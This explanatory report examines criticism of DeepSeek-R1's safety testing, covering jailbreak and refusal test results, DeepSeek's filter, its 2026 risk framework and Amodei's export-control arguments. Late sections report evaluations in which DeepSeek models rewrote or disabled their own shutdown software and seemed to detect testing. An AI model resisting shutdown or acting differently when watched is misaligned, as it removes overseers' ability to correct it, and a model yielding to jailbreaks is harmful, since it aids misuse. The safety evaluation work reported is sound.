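# Western AI lab leaders' criticism of DeepSeek-R1's safety testing

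## The release of DeepSeek-R1 and what DeepSeek disclosed about safety

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a large language model that anyone could download for free. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. In the weeks that followed, leaders of US AI companies criticised its safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that a DeepSeek model had done worse than any other in his company's tests for bioweapons information. US companies also cited DeepSeek's rise when they argued for government testing of AI models and for US export controls that limit sales of advanced AI chips to China.

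### How DeepSeek built R1

DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the raw version of a general-purpose model it had released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. DeepSeek's first paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes how the company applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base. The model attempted maths and coding problems, automatic checks marked its answers, and training strengthened whatever had led to correct ones. The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but it mixed languages and its output was hard to read.

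For R1 itself, DeepSeek trained V3-Base on a few thousand worked examples and then repeated the reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 samples of good reasoning, added about 200,000 samples of writing, translation and other ordinary tasks, and retrained V3-Base on the whole set. A final round of reinforcement learning covered all kinds of requests.

On the 2024 AIME, a US school mathematics competition, R1 solved 79.8% of problems on a single try. OpenAI's o1, which nobody outside OpenAI could download, solved 79.2%. DeepSeek also released six smaller models, which it made by training models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's outputs, a form of distillation.

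A little-known Chinese company had matched a leading US product, reported a low training cost and released its model for free. On 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell about 17% as investors questioned whether AI would need as many chips as they had assumed.

### What open weights do to safeguards

R1 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights (its trained parameters), run them and alter them. This matters for safety because a company that offers a model only through its own website can train the model to decline harmful requests and also add filters and monitoring to catch what the training misses.

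Someone who downloads the weights gets the trained-in refusals but none of the filters. A user with modest technical skill can then remove the refusals by training the model further on examples in which it complies. The developer will not see this happen and cannot recall the copies or repair them later. The same is true of Meta's and Alibaba's open-weight models.

### Three claims and two kinds of test

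People debating R1 often merge three claims that need separate evidence: that the model answers harmful requests, that DeepSeek did not test it for danger, and that DeepSeek did not publish its tests. Outsiders can check the first by prompting the model and the third by reading what DeepSeek published. Only DeepSeek can show whether it ran tests in private, and its silence is weak evidence either way.

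Outside testers quickly found evidence that R1 answers harmful requests. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 gave about ten times as many unsafe responses as o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model of the same period. R1's unsafe answers were also more detailed and easier to recognise as unsafe. Of the OpenAI models compared, only the much older GPT-3.5 seemed to do worse than R1, and nobody had checked that result by hand. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) lists other groups that reported serious weaknesses, including the security firms Enkrypt AI, Adversa AI and Chatterbox Labs, and a team from Cisco's Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania.

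Counting unsafe answers is a refusal test, which measures how often a model declines. A capability test measures whether the model's help would materially raise the danger if it didn't refuse. If baking sourdough bread were forbidden, researchers could test refusals by asking the model a hundred questions about sourdough and counting how many it declined. To test capability, they would switch the refusals off, give the model to people who had never baked, and compare their loaves with those of beginners who had only a search engine.

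Refusal tests and capability tests can give different results. One model might answer every dangerous question with instructions that don't work, while another refuses them all but has the knowledge to answer correctly. For an open-weight model, the capability test is more informative because the model's knowledge remains even if users remove the refusals.

### What DeepSeek published about R1

The January paper briefly describes R1's safety training. In the last round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek rewarded the model for harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and it judged harmlessness on the whole response, including the reasoning.

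*DeepSeek-R1* reports no test of whether the model's safety training worked. It compares the model with its rivals on twenty benchmarks, none of which measures safety. The paper mentions an effect only in passing, when discussing a test of factual questions in Chinese on which R1 scored 63.7% and V3 scored 68.0%. DeepSeek attributed the lower score to R1's tendency to decline certain questions after "safety RL" (reinforcement learning for safety), and said R1 could otherwise have scored above 70%. The paper does not identify the questions.

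DeepSeek disclosed much more about safety in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with a safety report in its supplement. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek added safety details in response to reviewers' comments. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) called DeepSeek the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on the safety risks of its own models. US companies usually report such tests in system cards, which they publish with a model without journal review.

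The supplement describes a filter that DeepSeek calls its risk control system. After each exchange, software checks the user's message for keywords from a list. If it finds one, it sends the exchange to DeepSeek-V3 with eleven written safety standards, and the system withdraws the answer if V3 finds a violation. As described, the system never sends V3 a harmful request that contains none of the keywords. DeepSeek reported most results with and without the filter, and only the figures without it apply to a downloaded copy.

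On six public safety benchmarks, R1 with the filter averaged 95.0%, similar to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (94.6%) and o1 (93.6%). Without the filter, its average fell to 85.9%, the lowest in the comparison. Most of the drop came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, where R1 scored 89.3% with the filter and 35.0% without it. DeepSeek attributed the weak HarmBench result to copyright-related requests, such as one for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", which R1 supplies when it should decline.

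That explanation looks incomplete given the results of DeepSeek's in-house test. The company wrote 20 questions on each of 28 subjects in both Chinese and English, for a total of 1,120. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers, and its judgments matched those of human judges in more than 95% of a sample. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of the questions about illegal and criminal behaviour, more than any other model in the comparison. With the filter, the figure was 6.6%. DeepSeek says in the supplement that R1 performs "exceptionally well" in this category, which is true only of the filtered result.

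DeepSeek then combined the questions with jailbreaks from a set of 2,232 templates. Jailbreaks are wordings designed to make a model answer what it would otherwise refuse. The table gives the percentages of responses that were unsafe and that were refusals.

| Model | Unsafe, asked directly | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Refused, asked directly | Refused, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | 3.6 | 21.9 |
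| OpenAI o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 50.4 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 | 17.1 | 57.3 |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8 | 29.7 | 5.4 | 25.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, filter | 5.3 | 2.3 | 25.4 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | 25.2 | 85.9 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, filter | 8.5 | 4.3 | 27.3 | 87.3 |

The 85.9% is the most important number DeepSeek has published about R1's safety. As DeepSeek points out, comparing it with o1's figure is not quite fair, because OpenAI probably runs its own filters. But the figure was only 29.7% for Qwen2.5, which is also an open-weight model, and 36.4% without the filter for V3, which was built from the same base as R1. Open weights alone therefore cannot explain R1's result. Something in the training that turned V3-Base into R1 seems to have made it much easier to manipulate. DeepSeek advised developers who run the model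 themselves to add a similar filter, but someone who runs it to get harmful answers can leave the filter out.

R1 looked better in a test across 50 languages, where it scored 74.2% without the filter, compared with 75.2% for GPT-4o and 88.3% for Claude. A refusal earned four out of five points.

These are all refusal tests. The eleven standards forbid advice on making weapons and "controlled biochemicals", but none of the tests in the safety report measures whether R1 could help someone make them. It is also unclear from the report what DeepSeek did before the release. DeepSeek took some of the benchmark scores from a public website in April 2025, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not exist when R1 came out, so at least part of the work came afterwards. DeepSeek says it built the in-house question set to monitor its models' safety, but gives no date for it.

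### A pledge made a month before the release

DeepSeek had promised to do safety testing in December 2024, when it and 16 other Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). An English translation lists it as "Beijing DeepQuest", a literal rendering of its Chinese name, but *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers) and *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) both confirm that DeepSeek signed.

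Signatories make six commitments. They promise to set up teams and procedures for managing risk, including "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", and to have specialists test models rigorously before each release or update. They also promise to protect data, secure their infrastructure, support safety research, and tell the public about a model's limitations and potential risks through its documentation, service agreements or other means.

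R1 appeared the following month with a paper that reported no safety tests and described no risks of misuse. This seems inconsistent with the promise of openness, though that promise is worded so loosely that a line in the terms of service might satisfy it. The omission does not prove that DeepSeek broke the promise to test.

The Chinese commitments are also less demanding than their Western counterpart. Singer explains that the pledge OpenAI, Anthropic and others made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 centres on red lines, meaning that a company names the capabilities it would consider too dangerous and says what it will do if a model reaches them. The Chinese text calls for "realistic safety risk baselines" and emphasises a model's reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law, but does not mention biological or chemical weapons. Both pledges are voluntary, but Singer thinks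 the Chinese one carries particular weight because it came from an alliance that works under the industry ministry's guidance.

### The 2026 models and a first safety framework

DeepSeek continued to disclose little about safety for most of 2026. The eight-page model card that DeepSeek (2026) published in April for its next major model, V4, covers architecture, licensing and training data but does not mention safety tests. The acceptable-use entry for the downloadable version cites only the MIT License, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict how people use the model.

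In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade AI companies, gave DeepSeek an F overall and an F for risk assessment. It noted that the company had "no published framework", meaning no public policy on which dangers it tests for and how it responds to the results. The US company xAI and the French company Mistral also received an F overall, and the highest grade was Anthropic's C+.

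This changed at the end of the year, when DeepSeek commissioned an outside evaluation of an updated V4 from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings and that the fee did not depend on them. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in the evaluation, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of runs without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them.

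On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a risk management policy, its first safety framework. It covers four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that every model DeepSeek intends to release as open weights must be tested in all four areas without the service's guardrails, because the guardrails are not included with the weights. In principle, this requirement addresses the main weakness of the filtered scores in the 2025 report.

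The policy sorts models into three tiers within each area. L1 covers models less capable than the strongest existing open-weight model, and DeepSeek may release their weights after a safety evaluation. L2 covers models that equal or exceed that open-weight model but fall short of the leading closed models, and these require further analysis and approval by an ethics committee. L3 covers models at the level of the leading closed models, and for these DeepSeek must also show a sufficient margin of safety before it releases the weights. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that the committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's own management and staff. DeepSeek also promises a model card with every general-purpose release, but a technical report only where it considers one appropriate.

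It is uncertain how much the framework will constrain DeepSeek. Liu doubts that companies will follow rules they set themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interest. The tiers also depend on what other developers have already released, so each stronger open-weight model from a competitor raises the capability level that DeepSeek can treat as L1.

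## Amodei's claim that DeepSeek did worst on a bioweapons test

ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, published an interview with Dario Amodei on 5 February 2025, about two weeks after R1's release. Most of the conversation was about chips and export controls. Near the end, the host, Jordan Schneider, asked whether Amodei wanted to say anything to DeepSeek.

Amodei said Anthropic's national security tests include whether a model can produce information about bioweapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. DeepSeek's model, he said, "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing this information. He called DeepSeek's staff talented engineers and asked them to take seriously "these concerns about AI system autonomy", meaning the danger that an AI system acts against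 its makers' intentions. But the test he cited as evidence concerned a different danger, that people use a model to do harm.

He then said he didn't think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", but they might be "later this year, perhaps next year". He hoped DeepSeek's engineers would come to the US to work for Anthropic or another company. Failing that, he hoped they would take the risks seriously where they were. Earlier in the interview, he had said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

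Amodei was warning DeepSeek about its future models. He did not claim that R1 could help anyone build a weapon, so his remark is narrower than it sounds when quoted alone.

Amodei's description also conflates a capability test with a refusal test. He said the test measured whether a model can produce hard-to-find information, but he ranked DeepSeek last at refusing to produce it and did not say how its answers compared in quality with other models' answers.

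Amodei left out most of the details needed to judge the result. He did not say which DeepSeek model was tested. R1 is the most likely candidate, since the interview was largely about it, but V3 had come out only weeks before. He also did not say how many questions the test had, which models did better, or whether Anthropic ran downloaded weights or used DeepSeek's own service, where a filter might have blocked some answers.

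### The figures Anthropic published later

A month later, in a filing dated 6 March, Anthropic (2025) told the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy that R1 had answered most questions about biological weaponisation in early tests, even when the wording made a malicious purpose clear. It added that DeepSeek did not show "direct national security-relevant capabilities". "Most" is weaker than Amodei's "absolutely no blocks whatsoever", and Anthropic did not explain the difference.

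In the same filing, Anthropic reported "concerning improvements" in the ability of its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet to support parts of bioweapons development. It found these in internal tests and confirmed them in exercises with the US and UK government AI institutes. By Anthropic's account, Claude therefore seems to have been closer than R1 to having dangerous knowledge, although R1 provided such information more readily.

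The first figures came in September 2025, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, answered written questions from members of the House of Representatives' select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, to which he had testified. *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025) describes a test of R1-0528, an update that DeepSeek had released in May. Anthropic gave the model 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponisation that subject-matter experts had rated "concerning". Clark compared the result with those of two Claude 4 models, which he did not name individually.

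| Model | Refused | Answered | Share refused | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 4 | 20 | 17% | 7–36% |
| Claude 4, first model | 13 | 11 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Claude 4, second model | 12 | 12 | 50% | 31–69% |

Clark did not provide the intervals, which treat the 24 questions as a random sample of all such questions and show the range of refusal rates that would fit each count reasonably well. The intervals are wide, and R1-0528's slightly overlaps both of the others, but a direct comparison is more informative. If R1-0528 really refused as often as the Claude models, a gap at least this large would occur about 1.5% of the time against the first Claude model and 3% against the second (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts). The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Anthropic also chose the questions, and the intervals can't account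 for any effect of that choice.

The Claude models answered about half of the questions that experts had rated concerning, a result that got less attention than it deserved. Clark gave the figures in answer to a question from Representative Haley Stevens, who had written that US models like Claude "consistently refuse" such requests. His figures contradict her claim, though he did not point this out.

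Clark did not describe what either company's models wrote when they did not refuse, so it is hard to know how much those answers matter. He wrote that the R1 models had no capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks", and that R1-0528 did about as well as the original R1 in biodefence tests. He also warned that "uninhibited models like R1-0528" could help people who were already pursuing harmful goals, which is consistent with his view of the national security risks only if the help is small.

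This also cannot be the test that Amodei described on the podcast, because R1-0528 did not exist in February. Clark gave no count for the original R1 and wrote only that it "rarely refused" compared with US models.

### How far to trust a competitor's private test

Anthropic sells a rival product, and it was pressing for tighter export controls that would hurt DeepSeek. It has kept the questions private, so nobody else can repeat the test. There are good reasons to keep them private, because expert-written questions about weapons could help people with harmful aims, and a developer who had seen them could train a model to refuse just those 24. But Anthropic could have named the model version and given the number of refusals in February without revealing the questions. It published a count seven months later, for a different version.

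However, Anthropic probably did not invent the result to damage a competitor, because several of its disclosures weaken its own case. It said that DeepSeek's model posed no new danger and that Anthropic's own models answered half of the questions. It has also published unflattering results about later Claude models. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that in some tests where Claude operated a computer, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of support to chemical weapons efforts. It seems reasonable to believe that R1 refused very little in Anthropic's test, but outsiders cannot check the comparison behind the claim that it did worse than almost every other model.

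Even a reliable count of R1's refusals would not show how dangerous the model was. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic tested its own models for this danger by giving groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte then graded the plans. Of the seven developers in the institute's survey, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, only Anthropic had run such a trial. Clark cited none for R1, so his reassurance about its capabilities is as hard to check as Amodei's criticism of its refusals.

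More refusals are not always better. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* mentions that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Much of the knowledge needed to fight a disease is also relevant to spreading one, so a model that refused all 24 questions might be a poor tool for legitimate biologists.

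There is better evidence for Amodei's forecast than for his ranking. In May 2025, a researcher who had led OpenAI's work on dangerous capabilities wrote in Lawfare that people could no longer count on AI models being unable to do serious harm, and asked what would follow from a widely available "DeepSeek for bioweapons". OpenAI later rated GPT-5, and then GPT-5.6, as "High" for biological risk. These are developers' judgments about closed models, but they make it harder to dismiss missing safeguards as unimportant because the models know too little.

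### Cisco's test and a reversed figure

Other testers had found R1 easy to misuse before the podcast appeared. On 31 January 2025, Singer, Karbasi and colleagues at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test of R1 that used 50 prompts drawn at random from the 400 in HarmBench. (This is Yaron Singer, not the Singer who analysed the Chinese safety commitments.) A program searched for a jailbreak for each prompt. Software detected refusals, and people checked the successful attacks. The test cost less than $50.

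The program found a working jailbreak for all 50 prompts on R1. Dyos (2025) reported in *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* that OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful answers to 26% of them.

Some accounts greatly exaggerated the contrast with other US models. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* that OpenAI's GPT-4o "blocked 86 percent of harmful prompts" in Cisco's study and that Google's Gemini blocked 64%. But Cisco measured the share of prompts for which an attack succeeded. If GPT-4o had blocked 86%, its attack success rate would have been 14%, well below o1-preview's. SecurityWeek reported rates between 36% and 96% for every model other than R1 and o1, which rules out 14% for GPT-4o.

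So 86% is the share of attacks that succeeded. A reader's comment under Cisco's post, complaining that the post was unfair to DeepSeek, also gives that number for ChatGPT. TechRadar's *DeepSeek 'incredibly vulnerable' to attacks, research claims* correctly treats 86% as an attack success rate but assigns it to "GPT 1.5 Pro", which is not a real model and looks like a mixture of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. CSIS probably reversed the Gemini figure too, but SecurityWeek's range cannot confirm this because a 36% success rate would fall within that range.

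The attacks succeeded on all 50 prompts against R1, 43 against GPT-4o and 13 against o1-preview. TechRadar reports a 96% success rate, or 48 prompts, against Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. R1 still came last, but the two-prompt difference from Llama could easily be chance. The test supports the claim that R1 had weak safeguards, but not that it was unusual among the models people were then using.

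The Cisco team suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have damaged R1's safety, but did not test this. Cisco also had a commercial interest, because it sells protection for AI systems and recommended that companies buy such protection from third parties. HarmBench covers misinformation, harassment and copyright as well as weapons, so the overall figure is weak evidence about biology.

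A later Cisco paper, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), gives another reason for caution. It found that closed models ranked differently when testers attacked them over several turns of conversation instead of one, and concluded that a single-turn success rate alone may not be enough to base safety decisions on. The Next Web reports that when Cisco tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on questions about biological weapons, none resisted fully, and attack success rates reached 88%.

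### CAISI's test of R1-0528

The strongest outside evidence came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests AI models. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4.

According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI described R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model, so the original R1 was presumably even less resistant.

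CAISI did not sell a competing model, so the main objection to Anthropic's test does not apply to CAISI's. The agency was not entirely disinterested, however. The Trump administration had instructed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The test's design therefore deserves a close look, but political framing alone could hardly produce a gap of 86 percentage points.

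NIST's summary gives no separate figures for biology or for gpt-oss, which is open-weight like R1-0528, though both would help in interpreting the gap. A low score for gpt-oss would suggest that DeepSeek could have trained its model to resist this jailbreak, while a high one would suggest that filters on the closed models accounted for much of the difference.

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, cites this result (94% against 8%) and does not mention the company's own 24 questions. By then R1-0528 was a year old, and DeepSeek had released V4.

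### DeepSeek's 2026 models

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro blocked 100% of harmful requests when testers asked directly, so "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" would be a false description of this model. Their report, *Security Stress Test*, was published by the safety research organisation FAR.AI. The requests covered biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats as well as cyberattacks and terrorism.

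With jailbreaks, however, the testers succeeded 98–100% of the time in every area. Some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, but this model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken. The testers used DeepSeek's official service for developers, so either DeepSeek was not running a filter there like the one it had described in *Nature*, or the filter did not stop the attacks.

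CAISI's work on V4 covers less than its work on R1-0528. Its main evaluation, CAISI (2026), published on 1 May, covers capability and cost but has no safeguards results. V4 Pro performed about as well overall as GPT-5, roughly eight months behind the leading US models. OpenAI had rated GPT-5 "High" for biological risk, so V4 Pro may have reached the level at which Amodei thought safeguards would start to matter. This is only an inference from general ability. CAISI tested V4 on science questions, including some in biology, but did not measure whether it could help someone make a weapon.

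CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) provides some evidence about V4's safeguards because it used V4 as a comparison model. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested but much more often than the US models. V4 therefore did worse than GLM-5.2, and the gap that Clark described in 2025 had not closed.

This does not contradict FAR.AI's finding, because V4 may refuse openly harmful questions but answer sensitive ones that aren't openly harmful. CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights with no added filters, while the US models had their public filters. This fairly compares what users would encounter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training. CAISI scored whether the models complied and how much detail they gave, but didn't check whether the answers were accurate. Because users can remove an open-weight model's refusals,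 CAISI treated its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse one.

As of December 2026, NIST's list of CAISI publications includes only two evaluations devoted to DeepSeek, from September 2025 and May 2026. Chinese and independent testers have done more on the newer versions. According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813 was safer than its predecessor, but its protections were still fragile against attempts to bypass them. The risk of misuse was most notable in cybersecurity.

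Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested V4.1 Flash-1017 in October 2026. Its 34 evaluations examined how the model behaves as an agent, not whether it gives out bioweapons information. This is closer to the concern about autonomy that Amodei had raised first. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones involving blackmail. But when warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of runs. The figure fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

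DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, free computing or special access, so Fangcun's test avoids the conflict of interest in Anthropic's. Its main weakness is that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested and may behave differently in ordinary use.

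## Amodei's essay on export controls and the case for a US lead

On 29 January 2025, a week before the bioweapons remark, Amodei published the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* on his website. Nvidia's shares had fallen two days earlier, and V3's reported training cost of $6 million had raised the question of whether US limits on chip sales had failed. Amodei argued that DeepSeek's success made the limits more important. He did not mention its safety testing.

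### Why V3's low cost did not surprise him

Amodei focused on V3, which he considered the real innovation. R1 added a second stage of training, which he thought was probably very cheap and which several companies could do at the time.

Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, as developers found ways to get the same performance from less computing power. The leading US models were about a year old, so an equally good model should by then have cost about a quarter as much to train. But he judged V3 to be about two times weaker, meaning that it performed like a US model trained with half the computing power. That halves the expected cost again, to about an eighth of what the US models cost.

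Eight times $6 million is $48 million, which roughly fits Amodei's statement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. The comparison is loose because he did not give Sonnet's exact cost and the fourfold annual rate was his own guess. A 2020 paper by his team estimated a rate of 1.68 times a year, counting only better algorithms. At that rate, V3 should have been about 3.4 times cheaper than Sonnet, and it would have beaten the trend if Sonnet cost more than about $20 million. Amodei's conclusion that V3 was "on-trend at best" therefore depends on his plausible view that progress had sped up since 2020.

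Amodei pointed out that $6 million was the cost of training one model, not of running DeepSeek. The company reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. He guessed that the major US AI companies had only two or three times as many.

### Millions of chips and two possible worlds

Amodei argued that cheaper training does not reduce the demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on training smarter models. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. Several US companies would have the chips. If China got them too, both countries would have very powerful AI, which he called a bipolar world. He feared that China would then put more of its talent and money into military uses and, with its large industrial base, take a commanding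 lead.

Amodei argued that if China could not get millions of chips, only the US and its allies would have the most advanced AI, at least for a time. He called this a "unipolar world" and thought the temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI systems can help build smarter ones. He wrote that well-enforced export controls were "the only thing" that could keep China from getting the chips.

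Amodei argued that DeepSeek's chips did not show that export controls had failed, because a company can hide $1 billion of purchases much more easily than $100 billion. DeepSeek reportedly had a mix of H100s, which the US had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China; H800s, which were legal until October 2023; and H20s, which were still legal and which Amodei wanted banned. He took the mix as a sign that the controls were working, since otherwise DeepSeek would probably have had only H100s. Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls.

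Amodei's argument for export controls does not depend on whether R1 was safe. He wrote that he did not see DeepSeek's staff as adversaries and that they seemed like "smart, curious researchers". He objected to the government they answered to. He said the controls were meant to prevent China from gaining military dominance, and that its people should still share in the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

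### How a lead could buy time for safety

Amodei linked export controls to safety in the ChinaTalk interview, when Schneider asked how someone who had warned about an AI race had come to support them. He replied that neither the US nor China would have a reason to stop if they were level, but that if the US were two years ahead, "maybe we can spend six months" making US systems safe and still be ahead.

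Export controls are meant to keep a country ahead by holding its rival back, which doesn't reduce the country's own time for care the way moving faster does. Amodei presented this as a guess and said it "may be futile". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already written in Situational Awareness in 2024 that "every month of lead will matter for safety too".

Amodei treated US competitors differently from Chinese ones because a US law would bind every US company. Under such a law, Anthropic could take precautions knowing that OpenAI, Meta, Google and xAI had to take them too, and even the threat of a law might make a careless company behave better. No authority can bind both the US and China in the same way. He thought agreements between the two countries were worth having because they might make things 10% safer, but he expected both to race by default.

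Amodei said a "truly convincing demonstration" that AI systems posed an imminent danger to human civilisation might change this, but he did not think anyone had produced one. He said people who wanted a pause should make finding that evidence their first task.

This argument has two problems. Even if the US led China, without a law a US company that stopped for six months would still lose ground to US rivals such as OpenAI. The essay and the interview also describe competing uses for the same lead. In the essay, the US might use AI to build smarter AI and so make its lead permanent, while in the interview it would use part of the lead to slow down.

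### Whether controls slow China or help Huawei

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's AI progress by pushing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. But Amodei thought DeepSeek had not faced a much worse chip shortage than US companies, so scarcity could not be the main reason for its innovations.

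Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes the ChinAI newsletter, worried that in the longer term, controls might lead China to develop its own advanced chips and rearrange its supply chains so that future controls have less effect. He repeated this argument in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026) and said it matters most if AI takes a decade or more to change the balance of power.

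Amodei had largely conceded the point about chips. He told Schneider that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but called that "almost irrelevant" because the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. So he and Ding disagree less about Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, than about when powerful AI will matter. A policy that delays China for five years and strengthens it afterwards may be worthwhile if Amodei is right about the timing, but if Ding is right, the US would face a stronger China and have gained little from the delay.

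Even supporters of the controls expected them only to delay China. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argued in March 2025 that they could "at best slow and disrupt" China's efforts, and only if the US prevented large-scale smuggling and kept Huawei and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia's chips.

The evidence since then partly supports both views. In April 2025, the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, as Amodei had urged. *Trump's restrictions on Nvidia's China sales may not be enough* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion charge as a result. The administration relented that summer, but in August the Chinese technology company Tencent described the shift in demand that Ding feared. It said it had no plans to buy H20s and would rely on more efficient software and Chinese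 chips, according to ETO's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025).

The Decoder reports that Anthropic's *2028* cites an analysis in which Huawei reaches only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's share could fall even if it makes more chips, since Nvidia may be growing faster, and Anthropic chose which analysis to cite. But if the estimate is roughly right, China will not have enough domestic chips to replace Nvidia's during the period Amodei cares about.

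### The forecast for 2026 and 2027

Amodei's forecast has a year left before its deadline. Ding mocked it from the start, writing in 2025 that powerful AI is "always two years away from being two years away". When Anthropic set out two new scenarios for 2028, Ding asked what had happened to 2026.

The joke that the forecast never gets nearer has held up less well than the rest of his critique. By June 2026, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies, and by September Amodei was reporting that AI had greatly accelerated its own development. AI is not yet better than almost everyone at almost everything, but it is much closer to that than the joke implied.

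Ding's stronger argument is about how a capability is adopted once it exists. He found that electricity took decades to transform militaries, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also disputes that China would win from parity, because it is slow to adopt new technology. Its businesses, for example, use cloud computing at half the US rate. Progress in the models doesn't refute any of this, though it could if AI also speeds up its own adoption, which Ding acknowledges is possible but doubts.

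Neither of the two worlds Amodei described has arrived. In January 2025, he estimated that V3 was close to US models 7 to 10 months older. In May 2026, CAISI found a similar gap of eight months for V4 Pro, though the methods differ, so the comparison is rough. Both gaps are shorter than the two-year lead Amodei had hoped for.

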